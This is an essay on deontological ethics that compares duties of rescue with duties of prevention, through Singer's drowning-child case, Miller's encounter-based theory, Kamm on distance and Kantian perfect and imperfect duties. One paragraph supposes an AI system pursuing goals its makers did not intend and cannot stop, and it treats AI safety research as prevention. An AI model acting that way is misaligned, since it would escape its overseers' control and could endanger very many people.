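# Rescue from present peril and prevention of future threats in deontological ethics

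## What rescue and prevention mean, and the cases used to test them

A duty of rescue is a duity to save someone from serious, near-certain harm when one can do so with only a modest sacrifice. The standard example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by can wade in and pull the child out, getting only his clothes muddy, and nearly everyone agrees that he must. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the duty covers only people who are already in danger or also people whom a vaccine or a mosquito net would keep out of danger.

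Singer (1972) introduced the pond case in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which he wrote in response to the crisis in East Bengal. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people there into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer looked for a principle that would explain the duty to rescue in the pond case, then asked what else it required. In its stronger version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version requires us only to prevent *very* bad things, and only when we need not give up anything morally significant. Singer thought the weaker version was enough for his purpose. Under the stronger version, a donor should keep giving until a further gift would cause him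 and his dependents as much suffering as it relieved. The weaker version may require less, but under it buying new clothes to look well-dressed while others starve is still wrong.

On either version, it makes no difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer said little about distance because he thought any principle of impartiality settled the matter. Nearness may once have made it easier to help well, but relief workers stationed in a famine area can direct aid almost as effectively as a neighbour could. He used the pond case to argue that numbers don't matter either, since a passer-by who sees other adults doing nothing is still obliged to go in. Even if £5 from everyone would be enough, it doesn't follow that a donor owes only £5, because not everyone is giving £5. Singer concluded that famine relief, which his society regarded as charity, was a duty.

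The word "prevent" in Singer's principle covers both pulling a child out of a pond and putting a fence around it. His example of the refugees in Bengal is mostly one of rescue at a distance, because they were already going hungry. The wording of the principle implies that a harm nobody yet faces should count equally with one already under way, but his arguments about distance and numbers don't directly support this.

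### Strict duties and duties with latitude

Many of the philosophers who resist that extension are deontologists. They hold that right and wrong do not depend only on how much good an act produces, whereas consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes alone. In a stock case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), five people will die unless each gets a transplant, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and sharing out his organs. If the killing would have no other relevant effects, a simple consequentialist has to say that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, while deontologists say that he may not. Deontologists typically add that people may pursue their own projects even when doing something else would do more good, which leaves room for discretion about helping strangers.

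The pond case is hard to fit into deontological theories because their strictest duties are mostly prohibitions. If a theory ties wrongness to what a person causes, holding a baby's head under water breaches a strict duty, while leaving a baby face down in a puddle breaches at most a duty of some other kind. A deontologist who thinks the passer-by has a strict duty to act must therefore explain why it is strict, in a way that doesn't extend to every preventable death in the world. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller attributes the strictness to the direct encounter between rescuer and victim.

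The general duty to help others is called beneficence, and most philosophers think it leaves latitude about whom to help, when and how much. Kant held that everyone must help others according to their means and that nobody has an unlimited duty to do so, but he did not say where the duty stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* gives an influential list of conditions under which helping becomes obligatory. The other person must be at risk of significant loss or damage to some basic interest. One's action, alone or together with other people's, must be necessary to prevent the loss and likely to succeed. It must not bring significant risks, costs or burdens on the helper, and the expected benefit must outweigh any burden. These conditions don't require the victim to be close, known or in immediate danger, and a small gift to a vaccination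 fund could arguably meet all of them. Bernard Gert, by contrast, denied that there is any general duty of beneficence. He thought that helping is only a moral ideal outside special roles.

Kantians often describe the contrast in terms of perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a specific act, such as returning a book on the promised day. An imperfect duty requires adopting an end, such as the welfare of others, and leaves latitude in how to pursue it, though a person who never helped anybody would plainly not have adopted that end. Igneski, in *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), classifies the duty to save the drowning child as perfect and the duty towards hungry people far away as imperfect. Someone with these duties may support a school this year and a famine fund the next, but may not leave a child to drown because he has already saved another.

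### Six features of a standard rescue

Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, describe rescue as averting threats of "near-certain, serious harm". They note that bioethicists have not settled how much a rescuer must sacrifice. Many writers limit the duty to small sacrifices. Yet many people think a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that is the only way to save a child caught on the tracks. Hardly anyone disputes a duty to rescue at "modest cost", but the duty may require larger sacrifices.

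Prevention is action that lowers the chance of a harm before anyone is in immediate danger from it. Examples include inspecting a mine and fencing the pond. Prevention can do as much good as rescue, or more, since a fence may save more children than any passer-by.

The pond case is poorly suited to showing why rescue might matter more, because it differs from the fence case in several ways at once. In the pond case, the harm is imminent, meaning that it will happen very soon unless someone acts. The child is physically close and is an identified victim, a particular person whom the passer-by can pick out. Without help, the child will almost certainly die. Help is likely to work, and only one person is there to give it.

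These features don't always occur together. A patient with a slow disease may be certain to die of it in ten years, while a hiker crossing a minefield may die in the next minute but probably won't. Eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure, who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987, was an identified victim but was far from most of the people who cared about her. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) recount in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* that her family received more than $700,000 in donations. They also mention conjoined twins who were identified victims but whom help was very unlikely to save, since their estimated chance of surviving the operation to separate them was below 1%.

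Philosophers build cases to hold some features fixed. Schmidtz, in *Islands in a Sea of Obligation*, compares a traffic accident with a letter asking for famine relief. In both, one hundred dollars will save a life, and the person deciding knows this, so any moral difference between the cases must come from something other than cost or certainty. A student *Study Guide* to Singer's essay moves the pond to another country and adds a button that saves the child. Pressing the button seems no more optional than wading in, which counts against treating distance alone as morally important.

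The list could be longer. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Unger separately considers whether the need is an emergency or a chronic horror. Miller notes that the child is not to blame for being in the water, and that there are no other children nearby who might jump in expecting to be rescued too.

### Identified and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the contrast between identified and statistical victims its best-known form in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and he predicted that small donations would swamp the post office. But if the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate without a sales tax, and preventable deaths would rise by a barely perceptible amount, few people, he thought, "will drop a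 tear or reach for their checkbooks". The girl is an identified victim, while the patients are statistical victims, because some people will die if the risk stays in place but nobody can say which. In medical ethics, the rule of rescue is the practice of saving identified people in peril even when the money would save more lives through prevention.

An identified victim need not have a known name, since the child in the pond is usually a stranger. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* adopts a definition by Cohen and colleagues, on which a person or group is identified if they stand out as being at high risk of great harm. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that identified victims are more vivid than statistical ones, that their deaths are usually certain unless someone acts, and that people usually decide about them after an accident instead of before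 it. The risk to them is also concentrated. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane with 120 aboard has crashed and killed everyone, they are 120 out of 120. By this measure, identified and statistical victims lie on a continuum from a small risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group.

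In a case from Stefánsson, a mine collapses and traps one miner, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would pay for safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point, which can be expected to save almost one life in total. Ex ante, judging by each person's chances before the outcome is known, the trapped miner has far more at stake than any of the others. Ex post, judging by the harms people end up suffering, either choice can be expected to leave about one miner dead. Anyone who still favors the rescue therefore has to appeal to something other than the number of lives.

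### The test cases compared

Side by side, the cases in these debates have less in common than the usual comparisons between them suggest.

| Case | Imminent harm | Victim nearby | Identified victim | Near-certain harm | Help likely to work | Single rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the pond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trapped miner | Yes | Yes, for the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
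| Vaccination | No | Varies | No | No | Yes, over many doses | No |
| Malaria bednets | No | Not for most donors | No | No | Yes, over many nets | No |
| Distant famine | For many | No | As a group only | For the worst off | If aid arrives | No |
| AI safety research | Disputed | Everyone may be exposed | No | Disputed | Unknown | No |

Famine relief is hard to classify as rescue or prevention. People in a refugee camp without food are already in danger, so relief is closer to rescue, even though a donor cannot identify the person a particular cheque will save.

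Bednets are easier to classify, though people often mistake them for rescue. The *Study Guide* likens wading into the pond to giving a few thousand dollars to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has long funded nets. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, describes nets that "reduce the risk of malaria" as a way "to save a child's life". The second phrase suggests rescue, but nets are prevention because they reduce risk. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths. The nets go to almost every household, whether or not anyone in it is ill, and some of the children they will save are not yet born.

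Malaria nets reduce any one child's risk of death by a small amount in absolute terms. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* puts the malaria death rate for under-fives in these areas at 0.88% a year without nets, and estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk by 24% to 56%, depending on location. That means roughly two to five fewer deaths for every thousand children protected for a year. Rulli and Millum describe a case in which medical researchers in sub-Saharan Africa meet a study participant with symptoms of cerebral malaria and can supply the drugs cheaply. Giving the drugs is rescue, although the disease is the same one that the nets help prevent.

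In *Saving and Letting Live*, Byrne (2025) defends a moral difference between failing to rescue a drowning child and failing to give Oxfam $4,000, enough in the aggregate to prevent a child's death. Singer would reject any such difference. But someone who accepts a duty to rescue the drowning child needs a further argument to establish a duty to buy bed nets, though it does not follow that a donor may keep the money.

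An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill a very large number of people or everyone. Someone might use an AI system to build a weapon, or a system acting on its own might pursue goals its makers did not intend and could not stop it from pursuing. AI safety research aims to make such events less likely. In the extreme case the risk is correlated, meaning that it strikes everyone exposed to it or nobody. A funder of tens of millions of malaria nets can be confident that the nets will save many children, but a researcher working to prevent extinction cannot be confident that the work will save anyone. If the catastrophe never happens, the researcher may never learn whether the work was the reason.

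Is the distinction between rescue and prevention principled, so that something about the pond makes the duty stricter, or do people simply find a statistic easier to ignore than a child? If it is principled, does work to avert an AI catastrophe count as rescue or prevention?

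## The view that rescue duties arise from a direct encounter

One way to defend the distinction is to say that the passer-by meets the child, while a donor doesn't meet the people a bednet will protect. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, bases a theory on this idea in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* and concludes that the duty is strict but narrow.

### A right to be rescued

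Miller begins with one rescuer and one victim. He argues that rescue is then a duty of justice, meaning that the victim has a right to the rescuer's help and that other people may enforce it. Suppose a bather is drowning while a strong swimmer looks on complacently. Miller thinks a third person on the beach, who cannot swim, may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. If the threat doesn't work, he may throw in the lens to show that he was serious. Few people would accept this treatment of someone who had merely declined to be generous.

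Not everyone agrees that the victim has a right to be rescued. Miller cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion for the view that ignoring the child would be reprehensible but would not breach any obligation. He leaves open whether the law should punish people who fail to rescue, and how large a sacrifice the duty can require.

If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, Miller follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that the rescuer may save either. The one who drowns has no complaint against him, because saving the other made it impossible to help. If he saves neither, he wrongs both. He may not deliberately make himself unable to help, say by handcuffing himself to a tree. He may choose whom to save on the basis of friendship or shared nationality, but he owes the duty equally to a foreigner, and Miller doesn't think he must take greater risks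 for a compatriot.

### Why a wider duty does not explain it

Singer derives the duty to save a drowning child from a general requirement to prevent harm. Miller offers two counterexamples. In the first, a relief official passes a drowning child while hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where a famine operation will stall without him. If he must save the child even though more people will die if he misses the plane, the duty to rescue cannot be part of a duty to minimise harm. In the second, Pol Pot is sinking in quicksand. Miller thinks we should pull him out even though he will go on to harm others, unless he is an immediate threat to the people around him, in which case leaving him to sink would be a form of defence.

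A consequentialist can accept that the official should leave the child and catch his plane, and explain our discomfort psychologically, as Unger does when he attributes it to how conspicuous the child's need is. Or he can recommend saving the person in front of you as a practical rule, because the outcome of that rescue is more certain than any calculation about Africa, another official may turn up, and the dictator may reform. Miller answers that we still believe in the duty to rescue even when we stipulate that walking on would certainly save more people.

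These cases count against a simple duty to minimise harm, at least for readers who share Miller's reactions (he admits that some people would leave Pol Pot where he is). They are much weaker evidence that the duty to rescue arises from the encounter, since other deontological theories could support the same verdicts. Reactions to the plane case also depend on how many people the famine operation would save. Miller says only "a number of lives", and someone who would stop for the child if five strangers would die as a result may hesitate if fifty thousand would.

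Several legal and political philosophers instead derive the duty from the social contract. On their view, people enter a state to protect their basic rights, and mostly do their part by obeying the law and paying taxes. Sometimes a citizen has to act directly, by reporting a fire or pulling someone out of a river, and the political community has then in effect conscripted him. This would explain why rescue is a matter of justice, but as Miller points out, a traveller has just as strong a duty to save a drowning stranger in a foreign country, where he is not party to the social contract.

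Miller makes a related complaint about T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, which covers preventing very bad things as well as relieving someone's dire plight, and so does not single out rescue in the literal sense. Singer disputes that literal rescue deserves to be singled out, so the complaint will not persuade anyone who shares his doubt. Miller partly concedes this when he says that the existing theories fall short "if we remain convinced" that the duty is special.

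### What closeness brings with it

The child's danger and the small sacrifice required for a rescue explain why somebody should act, but not why an enforceable duty should fall on whoever happens to be walking past. In an English case of 1970, Lord Reid called the link between a passer-by and a person in danger "mere accidental propinquity" and doubted that it could create a legal duty. Miller agrees with Singer that physical distance has no moral importance in itself, so he looks for morally important features that usually accompany closeness. He suggests unique vulnerability, personal encounter and responsibility for personal space. A standard rescue has all three, which is why closeness is enough to create the duty. In unusual cases, one or two of them might be present at a distance, and the duty might then exist there too.

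A victim can be uniquely vulnerable to someone nearby, because a rescuer must notice the victim and act quickly, and normally only someone nearby can do both. The victim then depends entirely on this one person's decision, unlike a hungry family with thousands of potential donors. Miller's own counterexample is a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. That victim depends on the operator as completely as the child depends on the passer-by, though they may be hundreds of miles apart. Miller replies that we must either stretch the meaning of "close" or accept a duty at a distance, and that for now closeness is still a good sign of special vulnerability. This is a significant concession, because if closeness is only a sign of vulnerability, then vulnerability should be what counts when only one of the two is present.

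The case of the relief official is a harder problem for this part of the theory. The famine operation will stall without him, so the people waiting for it also depend on him. If unique vulnerability were enough for a duty of justice, he would owe that duty to them as well as to the child, and Miller's rule for two victims would let him help either. Miller therefore has to rely on the encounter or on personal space to conclude that the official must stop for the child.

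Vulnerability doesn't obviously favour rescue over prevention either. If an engineer alone knows that a dam will fail in two years, everyone downstream depends on her, and it is hard to believe that she may keep quiet because the danger isn't immediate. Miller's theory requires an immediate threat as well as closeness. He could say that immediacy matters because it leaves no time for anyone else to help, whereas the engineer can tell others. That would explain why rescuers are so often the only people who can help, but not why the engineer's duty to warn others should be any less strict than a rescuer's duty to help.

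The second element, personal encounter, is more intuitive. The rescuer sees a person who needs help, and the victim sees a person who can give it. They may exchange words or only a look. Miller thinks that once this has happened it would be "appalling simply to turn and walk away" because helping was inconvenient. He accepts that closeness can occur without an encounter, and an encounter without closeness, for instance over the internet, though he doubts that remote encounters have the same moral weight. He claims only that closeness normally involves an encounter, and that this helps to explain why closeness matters to us. The case of a victim who is unconscious when the rescuer arrives suggests a limit to this explanation, because the duty to save him seems no weaker than the duty to save someone who can call out.

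An encounter may affect how much blame a person deserves for walking away, rather than whether he had a duty to help. In *Fellow Strangers*, Hartford (2021) separates the wrongness of an act from the blame its agent deserves. On the account she adopts, we blame people for showing too little concern for others, and what counts as enough concern changes when strangers meet. If someone lets a library door slam in the face of the person behind him, that person may fairly resent it, even though little was at stake and the two owed each other almost nothing a minute earlier. Hartford argues that a man who ignores someone bleeding at the roadside could be far more blameworthy than one who ignores an email from a charity, even if both acts were equally wrong.

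If so, the horror people feel at the passer-by who walks on is poor evidence for a special duty. Hartford does not show that no such duty exists, and she leaves open the possibility that closeness affects what morality requires. Her account also explains less about the case of the swimmer's camera. Anger at his callousness doesn't by itself entitle anyone to coerce him. If coercion is permissible on the beach but not against the man who deletes the email, there is still some difference in duty to explain.

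Miller's third element is the space around our bodies. We claim a kind of authority over this space, and object when a stranger stands too close or rearranges our things. Miller argues that whoever claims this authority should accept some responsibility for what happens there. We should not leave the space full of hazards for people who wander in innocently, and by extension we should help anyone who comes to harm inside it. The argument is relevant to how rescue relates to prevention because Miller starts from a duty to prevent harm and extends it to rescue.

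Personal space normally reaches only a few paces, while a lone swimmer may have to save someone fifty or a hundred yards out. Miller replies that the space changes size with the situation. A woman can demand that her stalker stay out of her sight, even if he never approaches or threatens her, so her rights extend much further than usual. He suggests that the urgency of a rescue may similarly expand the space around the rescuer. The stalking case shows that the boundary can move, but in the rescue case it moves because someone needs rescuing. A space that expands to include whoever we must save cannot explain why we must save them. Miller seems aware of the problem, since he says that if the argument fails on its own, it can still support the other two.

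Miller denies that a person can escape a rescue duty by leaving the personal space on which it depends. Once closeness has created the duty, it remains in force until the rescuer discharges it or circumstances change, for instance because a better swimmer arrives. People may, however, avoid such situations beforehand. Miller calls someone who takes the long way round so as never to pass the pond "something of a moral louse", but thinks he wrongs none of the children he might have saved. Miller allows that we may have to learn basic first aid, and that we must not disable ourselves so that we could never rescue anyone. Even so, his theory makes a sharp break at the moment of meeting, since leaving a minute afterwards violates someone's rights, while staying away a minute beforehand is only a flaw of character.

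### Whether distance matters in itself

Frances Kamm asks whether distance can matter when everything else is the same, which is a more general question than Miller's about why closeness shapes one particular duty. She constructs pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In one pair, a traveller abroad can save a drowning child by putting money into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. The pond is beside her in one version and in a distant part of the country in the other. In both, only she knows about the child and only she can help. Kamm thinks the traveller's duty is stronger when she is beside the pond.

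Not everyone will share that judgement. The student guide's case of pressing a button to save a child in a foreign pond has almost the same structure, yet distance seems to make no difference there. When such similar cases prompt different reactions, neither reaction is strong evidence. Igneski, replying to Kamm, thinks the duty's strictness depends on how definite the required act is, not on distance.

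Kamm also thinks that philosophers have described the problem too narrowly. *The new problem of distance in morality* (Kamm, 2012) describes a Standard View, on which the problem is whether we have a stronger duty to help strangers just because they are physically near us. But a rescue involves distances other than the one between the agent and the stranger. Kamm imagines people whose arms can stretch from one side of India to the other. Such a person could stand a thousand miles from a drowning child and still have a hand within reach of him. Kamm takes such cases to show that an agent who controls a means of rescue close to the victim counts as close in the sense that matters.

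Miller replies that if people could act at such distances, our whole understanding of moral agency would change, so the case is an unreliable guide to the morality of beings like us. This is a fair objection to the example of very long arms, but his own drone operator is in much the same position, and drones are real. Kamm's view, however, is hard to limit. If a very long arm or a drone can make someone near, then perhaps a relief truck that a donor has paid for also makes the donor near to the village where it is parked. One could answer that the donor does not control the truck, because somebody else has to decide to drive it. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but it makes the duty depend on control rather than distance.

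Even if nearness does strengthen the duty, the reason still needs explaining. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm's answer is that what is near a person matters more from his perspective than what is far away. Morality allows him to act from that perspective, and if he does, he acquires strong duties towards people near him. Miller accepts that people may give extra weight to their own interests and projects, but is not convinced that this gives them a greater responsibility for what happens nearby. Being permitted to favour what is near does not amount to being required to protect it. Kamm could reply that the duty is a condition of the permission. This is close to Miller's own claim that people who want control over their personal space must answer for what happens in it, and it leaves the same gap, because someone could give up the permission and ask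 to be free of the duty.

### The neighbour and the person involved

An older source for the idea of encounter is the parable of the Good Samaritan. When a lawyer asks Jesus who his neighbour is, Jesus tells of a wounded man lying on the road. A priest and a Levite avoid him, but a Samaritan, a member of a rival people, stops to help. In a 2003 essay on the parable, which Miller cites, Jeremy Waldron argues that proximity matters because of this sort of personal encounter. The Samaritan's only connection to the wounded man in the story is that he came upon him, and the priest and the Levite had to cross the road to avoid doing the same. Miller notes that the Samaritan goes well beyond a duty of rescue when he takes the man to an inn and pays the bill in advance.

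*Who is My Neighbour?*, an article on effective altruism with nearly the same title as Waldron's, adopts what it calls a less demanding interpretation of the parable. It concludes that technology, research and growing wealth have turned people who are distant in space into neighbours. It does not extend this to unidentified people who are distant in time, though it still finds reasons for Christians to help protect future humanity. On this reading, famine victims abroad are neighbours, but the unborn children whom some of today's preventive work will protect are not.

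Other philosophers separate the nearby case from general beneficence without relying on Miller's account of rights. In *Beneficence, duty and distance*, Richard Miller (2004) defends a Principle of Nearby Rescue based on a special responsiveness to urgent peril encountered close by. Since the principle does not derive from a demanding general duty to help, one can accept it without accepting Singer's conclusion. The principle also does not excuse the rich from helping the distant poor. Richard Miller thinks that ties between people in developed and developing countries may create further obligations to transfer benefits, separate from any duty of rescue.

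In her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard separates the elements that David Miller combines and treats each as its own ground for a duty to rescue. According to Blair's (2015) review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, she thinks that a person who is personally involved in an emergency must normally make a substantial one-off sacrifice to save a stranger, which might include a broken arm. Being physically near the victims, being the only one who can help, or having a personal encounter with them is normally enough to make a person involved. Miller's hard cases are therefore not much of a problem for her view. The drone operator is involved because nobody else can help, and the man who finds an unconscious stranger is involved because he is physically near.

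Each ground must now be sufficient on its own. Pummer and Crisp (2019), in *Rescue and personal involvement*, argue that Woollard's cases contain other differences that could be producing our reactions, and that in more carefully drawn cases neither proximity, nor being the only possible helper, nor a personal encounter seems enough to require a substantial sacrifice. If they are right, Woollard can no longer explain why the passer-by must risk a broken arm. The objection does not directly affect the less demanding duty to get one's clothes muddy. David Miller might also reply that the elements work together, so they should not be tested one at a time. But he would then have to withdraw his suggestion that one or two of them could create the duty at a distance.

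### A limit on what the duty can demand

Miller uses closeness to limit when a reason to help becomes an obligation. A critic may think it enough that the victim faces severe harm and the rescuer can prevent it with a modest sacrifice. Miller replies that these facts always give the rescuer a reason to help, but that turning every such reason into an obligation could leave her with very little freedom. Responsibility for protecting people's basic rights is usually shared, but it could in principle fall on one person again and again. Few people often find themselves close to someone who is about to die, so a duty triggered by closeness restricts freedom only slightly. It also spreads the restriction widely, since anyone might one day need rescuing or have to rescue someone else. Miller hopes this will reassure libertarians and Kantians, who tend to distrust positive duties of justice.

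Schmidtz has a related concern about the self. He argues that we accept some duties because they help make life meaningful, and must reject others for the same reason. Helping at an accident need not change the direction of anyone's life, but a duty to answer every appeal for famine relief would. He also identifies obstacles unrelated to closeness. We may not know whether intervening will do more good than harm, and institutions help settle what people can expect of one another.

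A limit can be convenient without being justified. A rule requiring us to save only people whose surnames begin with M would also protect our freedom, but nobody would defend it. The argument from freedom supports having *some* limit, but a cap on how much each person must give over a lifetime would protect our freedom just as well, and it would apply regardless of where the victims are.

Closeness also limits the burden of rescue unevenly. A doctor who lives beside a refugee camp meets people in mortal danger every day. Miller suggests that where rescues are frequent, society should assign the duty to paid professionals such as lifeguards. This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't settle what the doctor owes before anyone has been hired. Hartford describes the same problem among states. If proximity decides who must help, the heaviest obligations to refugees fall on the nearest countries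 instead of those most able to bear them, and refugees must make dangerous journeys to get close enough for their claims to count.

Woollard defends a limit better, because she bases it on an account of what it is for something to belong to a person. As Blair explains it, my car isn't mine if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive to work, and the same is true of my body. A duty to save a drowning child doesn't threaten my ownership of my body, because such emergencies are rare and the child needs my body only once. Woollard adds a separate duty to make regular, fairly small contributions towards ongoing needs such as poverty. Her account gives a reason to treat the drowning child differently from the famine appeal, while still requiring the donor to give something. But that reason is the rarity of such emergencies, and a rare emergency can occur at any distance. If someone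 learned, once in his life, that a single phone call would save a stranger in Peru, the distance would not excuse him from making it.

### When several people could help

Most real emergencies have more than one possible rescuer. The rescue may need several people or only one, or one person could manage alone but sharing the work would be fairer. Miller holds that in all these cases the duty of justice falls at first on the group, which must coordinate and give its members their parts. They might draw straws, or they might divide the work without speaking, with Anne and Bill each taking an oar while Cecile pushes the boat out. The division must be fair, so if the others pick Darren to go in alone because they are prejudiced against people like him, justice does not require him to go. Some philosophers doubt that strangers on a beach can have a collective duty before they have organised themselves.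 Miller replies that if they have a duty to organise, as one of these critics accepts, it is hard to see what that duty is for except the rescue.

Miller's view becomes harder to accept when coordination fails. Suppose a bather is drowning, and Alice tries to get the other bystanders to agree on a plan. She offers to go in herself if they choose her, but they can't be bothered. Miller says that Alice has a strong moral reason to save the bather and may well have a humanitarian duty to do so, but not a duty of justice. He compares Ben and Charles, who borrow Mary's car and damage it by accident. Each owes half the cost of the repair, and if Ben refuses to pay, Charles does not then owe Ben's half.

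The same reasoning applies when five rescuers face five victims and four rescuers turn away. Justice requires the one who remains to save one victim. He then has a very strong reason, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, to go back for the others if this does not demand too much of him. If he stops after saving one, only the four who turned away have wronged the victims. Miller holds that a humanitarian duty generally cannot be enforced, and that the person it would benefit has no right to its performance.

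Critics reply that the presence of the four does not change what the rescuer owes. Had he been alone, he would have owed help to all five victims, assuming he could save them without unreasonable sacrifice, so the arrival of four idle people seems to have left the victims worse off. Miller answers that the four, unlike rocks on the beach, could help and have chosen not to, and that principles of justice set out what each of us should do on the assumption that others will follow them too. His best example is a lifeguard who, told that someone is thrashing about far from shore, says he will see to it once he has finished his beer and sandwich. Another man swims out instead. That man could have forced the lifeguard to go and can demand compensation from him afterwards, while the lifeguard has no such claims against him.

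The lifeguard example is persuasive because the lifeguard took on the duty when he accepted the job, much as, in an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, a US Marine takes on a duty to try to rescue fellow Marines at great risk to his own life. The idle bystanders have accepted no such duty. It is easy to say that saving the bather was the lifeguard's task, but much harder to say that it was everybody's task and so, once the others had refused, not strictly Alice's. From the bather's point of view, Alice is just like Singer's passer-by. Miller can say that she should still go in and would be at fault if she didn't, but he cannot say that the bather has a right to her help, which was supposed to be the distinctive feature of rescue.

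Miller explicitly concludes that the duty of rescue cannot be extended to problems on the scale of world poverty. In a rescue, a meeting between two people settles who must act. These larger problems have millions of possible helpers and no agreed division of the work, so people must first work out who must act.

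## The Kantian view of a strict duty to rescue and a loose duty to help

Another explanation of why the passer-by must act is that he has little choice in how to help. Only one act will help the child in the pond, while a donor can help the poor in thousands of ways. Several followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant defend a strict duty to rescue on this basis. They need to explain why the duty is strict, because Kant himself put all help to strangers under the loose duty of beneficence.

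### How Kant derives the duty to help

Kant asks whether a person could will that everyone act on his principle, or maxim, as if it were a law of nature. Some maxims fail because nobody can conceive of such a world. If everyone made false promises whenever they needed money, nobody would believe the promises, so making them would no longer get anyone money. A maxim of never helping anyone doesn't fail in this way, since we can easily imagine a world where people leave one another alone. But Kant thinks nobody can rationally *will* such a world, because everyone sometimes needs help and would be giving up all hope of it. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (Hope 2022) treats this contrast as central. Perfect duties exclude maxims that we cannot conceive as universal laws, and imperfect duties exclude maxims that we can conceive as universal laws but cannot will.

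The argument proves rather little. As Formosa and Sticker point out in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, a man who resolves to help others once in his life would pass the test, because in a world of such people anyone in trouble would still have some hope. Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves supports a stronger duty. Besides leaving people alone, we must further, as far as we can, the permissible ends they set for themselves. Everyone must therefore adopt the happiness of others as an end, along with self-improvement.

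A duty to adopt an end leaves open what to do on a particular occasion. Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, draws on Thomas Hill's account of this latitude. Every duty leaves some room to judge whether it applies and to choose how to fulfil it, as when a debtor pays in cash or by cheque. Imperfect duties also allow a person to skip an act on one occasion if she is ready to do similar things on others. On Hill's reading, someone who has given a sensible amount of time to charity may turn down the next request and practise the clarinet instead.

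That result is acceptable for charity but alarming for rescue. Stohr imagines a driver who has already stopped for three injured motorists on her way home and then sees a fourth. She has plainly adopted the happiness of others as an end, but nobody thinks she may drive on. *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* (Sticker, 2019) describes a person beside a pond who practises her violin by playing a funeral dirge to a drowning child. She plays to develop her talents, which is also a duty, and not because she enjoys it.

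Sticker answers by looking at why Kant thinks we need help. Someone could consistently will that nobody help anyone with trivial things, and do without such help himself, but he cannot consistently will that everyone ignore what Kant calls distress (*Noth*), meaning serious need. A person who adopts the happiness of others as an end and then disregards their distress has missed the reason for adopting it. The violinist can put off practising until tomorrow, but not saving this child. In *Duties and Choices in Philanthropic Giving*, Hill also finds in Kant a more stringent duty to help people in distress when one easily can.

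This argument also supports prevention. Sticker bases the duty partly on a concern to avoid distress, as well as to be saved from it. If I cannot will a world in which nobody would pull me out of a river, I have much the same reason not to will one in which nobody repairs the bridge that keeps me from falling in.

### Igneski's argument from determinacy

For Sticker, rescue is an especially weighty part of an imperfect duty. Igneski (2001) argues in *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* that it is a perfect duty because the situation is morally determinate, meaning that it connects a particular rescuer with a particular victim. The passer-by and the donor have the same underlying reason to help, but the donor can act on it in many ways, and passing over any one of them doesn't amount to refusing to help. The passer-by faces one child, whose need only one act will meet. If he walks on,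 nothing he does later will make up for it. He therefore has no latitude left, and his duty is to perform that specific act.

On this view, distance does not itself affect how strict the duty to rescue is. Nearness is at most a sign that a situation is determinate, and a distant situation that is equally determinate creates an equally strict duty.

In *Rescue and the Duty to Aid*, Igneski says that neither the duty to rescue nor the duty to help the needy is necessarily stronger, and that they differ in what it takes to fulfil them. Once the child is safely on the bank, the passer-by has fulfilled the duty to rescue. Each person can do a share of helping the needy, but nobody ever finishes that duty. So her argument doesn't show that walking past the pond is worse than ignoring famine all one's life. On Hope's criterion, rescue is still an imperfect duty, however definite the act, because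 we can conceive of a world without it. The traditional Kantian view that perfect duties take precedence over imperfect ones therefore doesn't put rescue ahead of prevention. Igneski's label describes the structure of the duty, and giving rescue precedence would need a separate argument.

Determinacy is not enough to make a duty strict either. Suppose a tourist on a railway platform asks the only other passenger there to take his photograph. The person, the wish and the act are all definite, and nobody else can help. Most people would think a refusal rude, but no worse than that. For the duty to be as strict as it is in the pond case, something serious must also be at stake.

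### Need, indifference and rights

Barbara Herman makes the duty to help depend almost entirely on how serious the need is. In an essay that Stohr discusses at length, Herman argues for a duty of mutual aid, separate from ordinary kindness. Everyone has "true needs", which a person must satisfy to go on acting as a rational agent. Anyone may come to depend on others to meet these needs, so nobody can will that people ignore them. Changing a stranger's tyre is normally a kindness, but it becomes a duty if the stranger is on the way to hospital. A person who helped yesterday still has the duty today, however burdensome it is, unless helping would sacrifice their own true needs.

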